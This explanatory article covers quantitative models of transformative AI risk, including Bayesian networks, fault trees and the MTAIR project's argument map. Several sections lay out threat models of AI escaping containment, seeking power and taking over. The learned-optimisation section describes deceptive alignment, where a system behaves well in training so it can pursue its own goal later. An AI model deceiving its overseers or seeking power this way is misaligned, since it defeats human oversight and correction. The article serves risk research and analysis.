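# Bayesian Networks and Quantitative Argument Maps of Transformative AI Risk

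## Bayesian networks, argument maps and the AI risk argument

Bayesian networks and quantitative argument maps of AI risk are diagrams that split the case for catastrophe from advanced AI into propositions, connect them with arrows, and attach probabilities to them, so that anyone who accepts the inputs can compute an overall risk. The AI is usually transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers have drawn these diagrams since about 2016. Some cover the whole debate, like the map of hypotheses and disagreements in the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), and others follow a single threat, such as AI-assisted phishing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks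 in the 1980s, and people have since used them in medical diagnosis, fault detection and actuarial work.

### The argument

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in six premises. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. There will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems, which have the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

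Critics can attack any of these premises alone, and Thorstad cites people who do. Some doubt that anyone could build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070, and others deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. But the premises also depend on one another, and a numbered list doesn't show how. For example, developers have less reason to want a system if they can see that it is misaligned and that they could not control it, so the premise about incentives depends partly on the later premise about alignment. Another link comes from instrumental convergence, Thorstad's own target, which is roughly the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. Defenders of the argument use it to show both that alignment is difficult and that misaligned systems will seek power, so anyone who rejects it has to lower their confidence in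 both premises.

Carlsmith handles some of the dependence between premises by stating each premise on condition that the earlier ones hold. Thorstad drops these conditions, which matters little for discussing the premises one by one but would make a calculation wrong. A graph lets its author represent each dependence explicitly.

### Four kinds of graph

An argument map is the loosest kind. The glossary of *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis, defines argument mapping as "a method for visually representing the structure of arguments". In practice, claims are drawn as boxes, with arrows from reasons to whatever they support or undermine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) contains simple examples, which are causal chains drawn from speakers' statements about AI risk. One pattern, which covers 14 chains from 12 speakers, starts with AI systems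 that become vastly more capable and have goals at odds with human welfare. The systems preserve themselves and gather resources to serve those goals, and humanity ends up displaced or extinct. A reader can use a map like this to see which conclusions fail if a given claim fails, but not to calculate how likely a conclusion is, because the map assigns no probabilities to its claims.

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster. The analyst writes the disaster at the top, asks what would bring it about, joins the answers with AND and OR gates, and repeats the question for each answer until the events at the bottom are simple enough to estimate. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of the method, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. For AI, Touzet, Papadatos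 and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, sketch a tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with convincing synthetic media and a failure of human oversight among the branches beneath. (An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event forward through safeguards that hold or fail.)

A fault tree gives the probability of the disaster and its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that suffice to cause it. If two independent events have probabilities of 10% and 20%, an AND gate gives 2% and an OR gate gives 28%. These calculations are wrong if the two events share a cause that the tree omits. Gates also cannot represent causes that usually, but not always, produce their effect. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, add that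 the structure is static, which makes it awkward for tracking a technology when new evidence keeps arriving.

A Bayesian network replaces the fixed logic of a fault tree's gates with probabilities. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that arrows connect its nodes and no path along them leads back to its starting point. Each node stands for a proposition or quantity with a set of possible states. A node with an arrow into another is that node's parent. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Only the incoming edges determine a node's parameters (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). Nodes without parents, called root nodes, have only a prior probability. An AND gate is a special case in which every entry in the table is 0% or 100%, so an analyst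 can rewrite any ordinary fault tree as a Bayesian network.

Software can compute the probability of every node before any evidence comes in. It can also take an observation at any node and revise the probabilities of all the others, from effects back to causes as well as from causes to effects. This revision, called belief updating, is the main advantage of a network over a list of premises whose probabilities are multiplied.

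An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and payoffs to a network of uncertain quantities. One for AI risk might include a laboratory's choice between releasing a system now and testing it for another year, with a payoff that depends on that choice and on whether the system is misaligned. An analyst can use the diagram to compute the expected payoff of each option and the value of learning the answer to a question before choosing.

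None of these representations has become standard. Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which representation suits which class of AI risk. They also noted that when groups model the same scenario with different representations, comparing the outputs becomes a problem in itself.

### How the arrows enter the arithmetic

The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, through one formula:

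P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The left side is the probability that node 1 is in state x₁, node 2 in state x₂, and so on for all n nodes. The right side multiplies together one entry from each node's table. The probability of any other event, such as "catastrophe occurs", is the sum of this product over all the complete states in which the event is true.

Part of the formula is pure logic. For any quantities, in any order, the probability that they all take given values equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Because the graph has no cycles, its author can always order the nodes so that parents come before children. The substantive assumption is that each node's probability given all the earlier nodes is the same as its probability given its parents alone. A missing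 arrow from an earlier node to a later one therefore means that, once the states of the later node's parents are known, the earlier node gives no further information about it.

Those claims greatly reduce the number of probabilities that have to be specified. Six yes-or-no propositions need 63 probabilities if nothing is assumed about structure, but only 11 if they form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. The number rises fast as nodes gain more parents, which becomes a serious difficulty once experts have to fill in the tables.

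### Chain, common cause and common effect

Three arrangements of three nodes explain how information moves through any such graph. Most of the AI examples here come from Toby Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pilditch specialises in modelling inference and says he is not an expert in AI.

In a chain, one node leads to a second, which leads to a third. For example, an AGI is feasible to build, so somebody builds it, and then somebody deploys it. Evidence about feasibility changes the probability of deployment only by changing the probability that somebody builds an AGI. Someone who already knows that an AGI exists learns nothing more about deployment from the fact that it was feasible to build. Philosophers say that the middle node screens off the ends from each other.

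In a common cause, one node has arrows to two others. For example, human incentive for AGI affects both whether anyone builds it and whether anyone deploys it in a given setting. Instrumental convergence is likewise a parent of two premises in Carlsmith's argument, those about alignment and power-seeking, although here the arrows represent support between claims, not physical causes. As an invented example, suppose the instrumental convergence thesis has a 50% chance of being true, and each premise has a 90% chance if the thesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, independently of the other premise once the thesis is settled. Each premise then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the probability that both hold is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41%. The conditions attached to Carlsmith's premises matter because multiplying conditional probabilities gives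 the correct figure. The second premise has a probability of 82% given the first, and 50% of 82% is 41%.

Pilditch stresses the opposite danger, that overlooking a shared parent makes people overconfident. This is correct for evidence, because two reports that go back to one source deserve less weight than two independent reports. But when a series of premises must all be true and a shared parent favours all of them, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives a result that is too low.

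A common effect, also called a collider, has two arrows coming in. For example, feasibility and incentive both affect whether anyone builds an AGI. The two parents can be independent but become dependent once we observe the effect. If nobody has built an AGI even though everyone wanted one, the likely explanation is that it was not feasible.

### Pilditch's toy example

Pilditch uses a miniature network to show what happens when an analyst unpacks a hidden assumption. In the first version there are two nodes. An AGI build is feasible by some chosen date with probability 30%. If it is feasible, developers complete one with probability 80%, and if it is not feasible they cannot. The probability of a completed AGI is

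0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 24%.

The second version adds incentive as another parent. There is an incentive with probability 60%. Given feasibility, developers complete the build with probability 90% if there is an incentive and 5% if there is none. Now the probability is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.162 + 0.006 = 16.8%.

Pilditch rounds this to about 17% and concludes that the two-node version's estimate was too high. Such overestimates, Pilditch adds, can compound when each is used in a further calculation.

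The conclusion does not follow from the arithmetic. The 80% in the first version was the probability of completion given feasibility, whether or not the incentive was present. The second version implies a value for the same probability, which is the average of its two completion rates weighted by how likely the incentive is: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%. With 56% in place of 80%, the two-node network also gives 16.8%. The estimate changed because the completion probability fell from 80% to 56%, not because the network gained a node. If the new inputs had included a 95% chance of incentive, adding the same node would have raised the estimate to 25.7%.

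The exercise exposed a conflict between two sets of inputs without settling which was at fault. Someone confident in the 80% could keep it by raising the chance of incentive to about 88%, or by allowing a 65% chance that developers finish without an incentive. Pilditch's figures could also all be right if the second network is missing an arrow between feasibility and incentive, which it treats as independent. If people want AGI more when it is within reach, with incentive at about 88% if a build is feasible and about 48% if not, then overall incentive is still 60%, completion given feasibility is still 80%, and the answer returns to 24%.

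The example can be read more charitably. A person who estimates 80% may have been imagining a world in which everyone wants AGI, and so may have answered a narrower question than the one asked. Asking about incentive separately reveals this, and in that case the drop to 16.8% is a real correction. But adding parents to a node does not by itself make anything less likely, so this reading needs evidence about how people make estimates.

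### Observing and intervening

The three-node network can also show the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. Feasibility and incentive are independent until the outcome is known. Suppose the date passes and nobody has completed an AGI. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a build was feasible falls from 30% to about 16%. Learning that there was no incentive raises it back to about 29%, because the lack of incentive is enough to explain the outcome. Learning instead that there was an incentive lowers it to about 4%.

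Now suppose a government forbids AGI development and enforces the ban perfectly. Again nobody completes an AGI, but this time its absence is no evidence about feasibility or incentive, so their probabilities stay at 30% and 60%. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, states the general rule that conditioning on a variable takes the probability distribution as it stands, whereas intervening changes it. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after observing x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after somebody sets x.

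Calculating the effect of an intervention requires only a small change to the factorisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, an analyst removes the arrows into the chosen node, replaces its factor with a probability of 1 for the imposed state, and leaves every other factor unchanged. The intervention can then change the probabilities only of nodes downstream. The incentive node in the toy network is a root, with no arrows to remove, so observing an absence of incentive and abolishing the incentive give the same 1.5% chance of a completed AGI.

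All this assumes that the arrows point from causes to effects, but probabilities alone often cannot show their direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard example. A chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain reversed, and a common cause Y of both X and Z all fit the same pattern, in which X and Z are related until Y is known. The three graphs fit the same observations but imply different effects of changing Y. A network of AI risk whose arrows stand only for evidence can therefore be used to update an estimate with new information, but not to forecast the effect of a ban or a safety programme. Many arrows in the MTAIR map are evidential, because its builders drew one wherever information about one question bears on another, whether or not the first causes the second.

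## How the MTAIR project mapped the debate

The MTAIR map had two main predecessors, a fault tree from 2016 and a diagram of disagreements from 2019. The fault tree has clearly defined logic but covers only one kind of catastrophe. The 2019 diagram covers more of the debate, but its arrows are too loosely defined to calculate with. The MTAIR team set out to extend the 2019 diagram and eventually quantify it.

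### A fault tree of superintelligence

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combines a fault tree with an influence diagram. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the model, people first build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI improves itself repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead over humanity to take over the world. It then uses that advantage to cause the catastrophe.

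The catastrophe requires six conditions: (1) self-improvement can lead to superintelligence, (2) somebody builds a seed AI, (3) containment fails, (4) people fail to make the AI's goals safe, (5) the AI does not make them safe by itself, and (6) nothing deters it from acting on them. Preventing any one of these prevents the catastrophe. The list also helps show where a sceptic disagrees with the argument. Someone who expects any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative, for example, denies the fifth condition.

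The influence diagram adds five interventions: setting up review boards for risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. Barrett and Baum drew separate arrows from an intervention to each event at the bottom of the tree, because an intervention might work well on one event and badly on another. For example, review boards might stop a large project to build a brain-inspired AI but miss an AI that emerges from the internet. Support for safety research has 30 of these arrows, because each of three approaches to making goals safe can fail in five ways, either before or during takeoff.

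Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. They were also unsure about some of the logic, and marked two gates "AND/OR?". One of these joins the failures of four safety measures that developers might build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself. If any one measure is enough for safety, the safeguards fail only when all four fail, so the gate is AND. If safety needs all four, the safeguards fail when any one fails, so the gate is OR. In an invented example where each measure fails independently with probability 50%, the safeguards have a 6% chance of failing with an AND gate and a 94% chance with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggested running the model with every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each.

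Their account of containment shows how easily an author can confuse AND and OR gates. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. The next sentence restates this as an AI taking off *and* the resulting superintelligence escaping containment. Only the second version fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that never takes off cannot gain one, even if the later barriers are weak.

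Barrett and Baum's model covers only catastrophes that involve recursive self-improvement. They also assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's final premise is that it is. A probability from their tree would therefore not be comparable with one from Carlsmith's argument. A decade later, Jackson and colleagues still described the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested.

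### A diagram of cruxes

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed disagreements among researchers. They were looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's overall view of the risk. The diagram's boxes contain disputed hypotheses, failure scenarios and approaches to research, and arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" show where an answer leads.

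One crux is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with open-ended goals. The main alternative is a collection of specialised AI services. Cottier and Shah link this question to whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. A goal-directed system might have reasons to deceive its overseers until it was too late to stop it. The dispute about agency affects which safety research is worth doing. Someone who expects both an agent and a hidden failure has grounds to demand something close to a mathematical proof of alignment before anyone runs the system, while someone who expects neither can rely more on correcting problems as they appear.

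Cottier and Shah also separated two questions that published work had often treated as one: whether AI capabilities might jump suddenly on the way to AGI, and whether they might jump after AGI exists. A jump on the way to AGI would most likely come from a new algorithm, a change of architecture or a large increase in resources, while a later jump would most likely come from the system improving itself. Either would leave less opportunity to correct mistakes.

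The diagram has no probabilities, and Cottier and Shah warned that its arrows stand for evidence or "soft relations", not logical implications. They left out premises they considered important but uncontroversial among safety researchers. A reader pointed out two larger gaps. The diagram omits deliberate misuse of AI and indirect dangers, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. It also omits non-technical cruxes, such as whether developers will be careful by default. The second gap matters for the diagram's question about correcting problems as they appear, since developers must be willing to stop and fix them. One author agreed that the diagram should expand in that direction.

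In another exchange, a reader suggested adding an arrow from agent-like AI to the problem of getting an AI to behave as intended. The author replied that the arrow might make sense, but that the link was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out weak links is sensible in a drawing, but anyone who turns a map like this into a Bayesian network has to check the missing arrows as well as the ones shown.

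### The team and its two stages

MTAIR began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which funded it for one year under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". Members from outside the laboratory worked as volunteers and later received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Daniel Eth, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander led the project. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute funded Eth. Englander, an applied mathematician at the laboratory, continued under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. Cottier joined the team, and Shah commented on its drafts.

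The team published a preliminary version in 2021 as eight posts: an introduction, six on parts of the model, and one on elicitation (the structured collection of expert judgements). In the index to the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, David Manheim (2021) says the posts were also meant to draw criticism, which the team counted as a form of elicitation. Seven members signed the June 2022 summary report.

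The plan had two stages. In the first, the team would read the literature, consult researchers and draw a qualitative map of hypotheses, research agendas and catastrophe scenarios. In the second, experts would supply probabilities and their beliefs about which questions bear on which others, and the team would combine these with any available data. A Monte Carlo simulation would then draw a random value for each uncertain input, calculate everything that depends on these values, and repeat the process many times. The share of runs that ended in catastrophe would be the model's estimate of the risk. Users who disagreed with the experts could enter their own figures.

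The team wanted the finished model to help with decisions as well as forecasts. A funder could use it to see, for example, how the benefit of an alignment strategy changes if hardware improves faster than expected. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study from the maker of Analytica, the software the team used, describes a node for deciding what kind of research to fund. That node makes the map an influence diagram.

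### How to read the diagrams

In Analytica, an oval or rounded rectangle with a thin outline is a variable node, which stands for a hypothesis, a crux or some other quantity. A bold outline marks a module, which contains its own diagram. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. An alias node, with its name in italics, is a copy of a node from elsewhere in the model, used to avoid drawing long arrows across the page. A loose arrowhead on a node means the node connects to something outside the current diagram. Colours help readers group related nodes but have no formal meaning in the software.

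When a module contains an alias from another module, Analytica may draw a double-headed arrow between the two. The arrow looks like a feedback loop, but influence still runs in only one direction and the underlying graph has no cycles.

Some arrows in these diagrams represent causes and others only evidence, but they look the same. The arrow from a project's budget to the computing power it can buy is causal. An example of an evidential link is the model's optional adjustment against very early dates for human-level AI, meant for users who believe that AI would already be causing more disruption if human-level AI were close. This belief changes the estimated date but does not affect when anyone builds the technology.

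The team chose Analytica over standard software for Bayesian networks partly because such networks need so many inputs. If a node and its four parents have three possible states each, the node's probability table has 81 rows. In Analytica, the modeller can replace the table with a formula, use continuous quantities such as dollars or years, and leave a node undefined until later. However, evidence in an Analytica model moves only in the direction of the arrows. If human-level AI arrived next year, a Bayesian network could revise the probabilities of the hypotheses upstream, but the MTAIR model could not without extra work.

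The team also saw it as an advantage that Analytica's nodes need not be conditionally independent, but this is doubtful for a probabilistic model. If the software draws each node's value at random given only the values of its parents, the result has the same independences as a Bayesian network with the same arrows, and a missing arrow does just as much harm. Making several nodes depend on a shared input, such as which expert's viewpoint is correct, avoids this, but it amounts to adding a common parent.

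### From inputs to failure modes

The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defined as machines that can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can quickly learn to. The machines may do this individually or collectively, so a large group of specialised systems could qualify. The team avoided the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI" because many people read disputed assumptions into them, though it regarded HLMI as a likely cause of transformative AI.

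The inputs are on the left of the top-level diagram. One module estimates how much computing power an HLMI project could obtain in a given year. Others cover AI progress and what HLMI would require, advances in neuroscience, and whether companies or governments race to build HLMI. Another module collects analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, including evidence from human evolution about how hard it is to make a mind slightly smarter. This module affects both the expected date of HLMI and the expected speed of progress afterwards.

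These inputs feed into the section of the map on paths to HLMI, which outputs an arrival date and a type of system. The date determines how long safety researchers have to work, and the type affects which problems they must solve. The next section covers takeoff, the passage from HLMI to far more capable AI, which may be gradual or sudden. A nearby section covers learned optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues goals of its own. The standard analogy is evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans who want other things as well.

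Safety agendas appear along the top of the diagram, and the map includes two ways they could prevent misalignment. Researchers might align HLMI before it arrives, or keep it correctable so that people can fix its faults as they appear. The second option is similar to the feedback approach in Cottier and Shah's diagram. Misaligned HLMI results only if HLMI is built and both options fail.

The failure modes are at the lower right of the map. In "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", one project or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and causes an existential catastrophe. This includes cases in which the AI does what its operators want but the operators are dangerous, so the map covers some of the misuse missing from the 2019 diagram. In "Loss of Control", nobody gains such an advantage, but humanity loses control of the future gradually or in a sudden collapse. The team did not model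 the catastrophes in detail, and the map ends at points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely.

The team gave the example of whether HLMI will be an agent, a dispute that affects much of the map. The answer affects how likely HLMI is to try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate debate, and the answer partly determines how fast takeoff could be, which changes the probability of catastrophe. People can disagree about each of these probabilities and about whether the links exist.

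### Which parts had numbers

The most quantitative part by 2022 was the forecast of when HLMI would arrive. The team calculated available computing power by dividing a project's budget by the price of computation. The budget started at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021, and could rise to about 1% of the richest country's GDP if a government launched an effort like the Apollo programme. The team used five reference estimates of the computation needed, four of them adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and planned to put a wide probability distribution around each. Among the failure modes, a project that outgrew the rest of the economy would count as having taken over once it produced more than half of world GDP. These figures were modelling assumptions, not probabilities from an expert panel.

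Other parts of the model had arrows but few numbers. The team was unsure how to model the software needed for AI that combines statistical learning with symbolic reasoning, so it used a very simple placeholder and asked readers for ideas. It called its treatment of the safety agendas "only approximate". The module on whether HLMI would be a goal-maximising agent was unfinished, and the 2021 posts did not cover it, even though agency was one of the main cruxes in Cottier and Shah's diagram.

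The MTAIR team built software for estimating risk before it produced estimates. Englander wrote in 2021 that users could already enter numbers and see updated results on a dashboard the team had built. But the team had not done much of the quantitative work or any formal elicitation. The 2022 *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can incorporate probabilities, rather than an estimate of the risk. Members of the team published a calculation of existential risk in 2023. According to Analytica, the second stage aimed to quantify only selected forecasts, risks and interventions.

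Analytica's free edition lets people change the inputs of a model of any size, but they can create no more than 100 variables or other objects with it. Editing the structure of the full MTAIR model required an expensive licence, although the team regarded both its structure and its numbers as open to dispute.

The team had doubts about the second stage from the start. It called long-term forecasts about a subject as uncertain and disputed as AI "extremely unreliable", but argued for making them anyway because people who decide which research to fund already rely on implicit probabilities, and explicit ones are easier to examine. It also accepted that the conceptual map might be more valuable than the quantitative estimates. In the debate about learned optimisation, for example, researchers disagree about what counts as a mesa-optimiser, so if they gave different probabilities that one will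 emerge, they might be answering different questions. Averaging their answers would hide the disagreement that the map was meant to show.

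## The dependencies between takeoff, alignment and response

Most of the dependence between the premises of the AI risk argument is inside MTAIR's modules, where a few questions are parents of many nodes that look unrelated on the top-level diagram. Nobody has measured how strong these links are. Each arrow records a reason somebody gave in the debate, which others may reject.

### How hard it is to make a mind smarter

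One of the most connected questions is how hard it will be to make AI slightly smarter once it reaches roughly human level. The team draws evidence from human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and recent machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be sudden, thinks such improvements will be easy, partly because the human genome is small, which suggests that the brain has a simple design. The economist Robin Hanson uses citations as evidence against this view. If machine learning advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive an unusually large share of its citations, and he doubts that they do.

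The team combines this evidence with a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, such as "the brain's neocortex has a uniform structure", the user estimates how likely the claim would be if improvements were easy and if they were hard. The ratio of these two likelihoods determines how far the claim shifts the estimate. This separates whether a claim is true from how relevant it is. For example, biologists may be able to establish that intelligence rose unusually fast among our ancestors, but what that implies about computers is much less clear.

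The classifier is "naive" because it treats the claims as independent once the difficulty is known. That is doubtful here, since a small genome and a uniform neocortex are both signs of a simple brain. In an invented example, the probability that improvements are easy starts at 50%, and two claims are each twice as likely to be true if improvements are easy as if they are hard. The two claims raise the probability to 80% if they are independent, but only to 67% if the second repeats the first.

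The difficulty of making improvements affects both when and how HLMI arrives. If improvements are easy, the team gives more weight to low estimates of the computing power HLMI needs and considers the software for several routes more feasible, so it expects HLMI sooner. Easy improvements also mean that fewer breakthroughs remain, so each one is a bigger step and HLMI is more likely to arrive in a jump. The team also treats an early date as evidence that few breakthroughs remain, which makes a jump more likely.

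A reader of the 2021 posts pointed out a view that doesn't fit this pattern. Someone who believes that today's methods are a dead end without one crucial missing insight could expect HLMI to come late but suddenly. The team agreed that a single big breakthrough was one way improvements could be easy, and dealt with it in the takeoff module.

The shared parent node is partly the team's interpretation. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about takeoff, and also about whether human evolution is an example of a huge gain in ability under constant selection for intelligence. The team supposed that an unstated belief about the difficulty of improvements connects the two disagreements, and made that belief a node. By drawing the map, the team found that the same evidence recurs in debates about when transformative AI will arrive and about takeoff, but it assumed that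 a single quantity explains why.

### How the route affects takeoff

The map has six named routes to HLMI and a catch-all for others. They include current deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, and whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular person's brain on a computer. In the map, the route has only a limited connection to how fast takeoff is. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) divides takeoff into four questions and summarises the public positions of three researchers and a generic sceptic as follows.

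| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump in ability around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time for the economy to double | Ever shorter, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever shorter, after full doublings of about a year | Weeks to months | Years or longer |
| HLMI spread among many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

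An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes almost vertical. A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden gain, far above the previous trend, that does not come from this loop. "Takeoff speed" in the map means only the growth rate of the world economy once HLMI is a mature technology, so it can be high without an intelligence explosion. Going by the agricultural and industrial revolutions alone, Martin and Eth would expect the next transition to shorten the economy's doubling time to days to weeks.

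The route to advanced AI affects whether capability jumps and by how much. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a jump occurs when a system with slightly too little computing power is much less capable than one with enough. If software is last, a jump occurs when the final piece makes the rest work. The team considers whole brain emulation a likely example, since 99% of an emulation presumably has far less than 99% of a person's abilities. Without such a missing piece, the size of the last step depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth assume that all breakthroughs are about the same size, so the last one is a larger step if only a few are needed than if a hundred are.

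Their category of "few" breakthroughs runs from zero to nine, which combines two very different cases. One remaining breakthrough could produce a large jump, but if developers reach HLMI just by refining and enlarging current systems, there is no final breakthrough to cause one. The hardware branch covers this second case only when computing power is the last obstacle.

Martin and Eth deliberately omitted an arrow from the HLMI route node to the intelligence explosion node. They reason that if the first kind of HLMI cannot start an explosion but another kind can, somebody will eventually build the other kind. This is reasonable for estimating whether an explosion ever happens. But the answer would be the same whether the explosion started at once or 30 years later, when the second kind was built, even though the delay would give people time to prepare.

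### How the route affects alignment

The route to HLMI is also a parent of learned optimisation. Cottier's *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021) draws mostly on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the term "mesa-optimization". Deep learning and simulated evolution both search through many possible algorithms, so they could find one that itself performs a search. Whole brain emulation involves no such training process.

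In Cottier's module, alignment fails in this way only if four conditions hold: the HLMI contains a learned optimiser, the optimiser's goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere, the mismatch is too serious to correct safely, and nobody stops deployment. For example, suppose developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a red exit door among other red doors. The system might learn to search efficiently for red doors. In a new maze, it would still search efficiently, but for red doors instead of the exit.

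The more worrying case is deception, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects to pursue its real goal later. Cottier compares such a system to an employee on trial who works hard to get a permanent job and then does as little as possible. One argument for expecting deception is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to deceive, whereas a correctable system needs a specific pointer to what its designers want. But deception also requires the system to care about future situations and to understand its own training. Christiano is more optimistic about correctable systems, and argues that a system that is correctable enough will tend to become more so.

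Revising a belief about a shared parent can make one danger less likely and another more likely. For example, someone who used to expect whole brain emulation and now expects deep learning has less reason to worry about a missing piece that causes a sudden jump, and more reason to worry about a learned optimiser with the wrong goal.

### How takeoff affects both safeguards

In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021), the map's two safeguards, aligning HLMI in advance and correcting it afterwards, depend on different things. Alignment in advance depends on safety research finishing before HLMI arrives. This is one of the conditions for success in the team's model of iterated distillation and amplification, a research programme that aims to build capable systems out of weaker ones that people already trust. The team allows some extra time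 if a warning leads people to speed up safety work.

Takeoff affects whether HLMI can be corrected afterwards, since a fast or sudden rise in ability leaves less time to fix bad behaviour. The essay *takes on takeoff* adds that safety techniques developed before a jump may stop working after it, and that methods in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones work only if the gap stays small. A warning incident might also come too late for anyone to coordinate a slowdown.

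Easy improvements in intelligence make both an early arrival, which threatens one safeguard, and a sudden arrival, which threatens the other, more likely. Because the two safeguards can fail for the same reason, multiplying separate estimates of each failure would underestimate the risk that both fail.

Takeoff speed also affects whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Faster growth widens the gap between the leader and its rivals, who may give up or be absorbed. The team calculates how long the leader would need to outgrow the rest of the world and compares this with its lead. In an invented example, a project with 0.1% of the world economy needs about ten doublings to match the rest of the world, if the rest does not grow. It would need a lead of ten months if it doubled every month, or ten years if it doubled every year.

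The team regards this as an upper limit on the advantage needed, since Hitler took over Germany by manipulating its politics, without first acquiring half its economy. Martin and Eth note, however, that if faster growth accelerated every project equally, nobody would pull ahead. The link therefore depends on AI research speeding up more than the society around it, which they expect but cannot quantify.

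A slower takeoff can still end in catastrophe, because the map's "Loss of Control" outcomes become possible when no project gains a decisive advantage. In one, many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want. In another, influence-seeking systems collectively take power. In a third, which requires no technical misalignment, competition between people with well-behaved AI destroys most of what they value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that people should prepare for more than misalignment. In the model, a faster takeoff therefore partly moves probability from one kind of catastrophe to another, and its effect on the total risk depends on numbers the team did not have.

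The map includes governments mainly as one of the "governing systems" that could stop a leading project, along with institutions, laws, norms and rival AI projects. Martin and Eth also acknowledge that regulation and slow politics could reduce growth after HLMI, but say this part of the model needs much more detail. Because the map is acyclic, it cannot represent a feedback loop in which a fast takeoff leads a government to tighten its rules, which then slows takeoff.

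### Where agency enters

The team links agency to takeoff through self-modification. This link makes sense if greater ability would help an agent achieve its goals, since such an agent could start an intelligence explosion without anyone ordering it to.

The conditions for an explosion in Martin and Eth's module do not include agency. HLMI could by definition do AI research, whether on its own initiative or on request. For the software route, HLMI must exist, further improvements must not become much harder, intelligence must have no nearby upper limit, and the main bottleneck must be intelligence itself rather than something like slow physical experiments. The AI researcher François Chollet disputes the last condition because he thinks progress needs feedback from the environment that nobody can speed up at will. In a parallel hardware route, HLMI designs better chips that run more HLMI.

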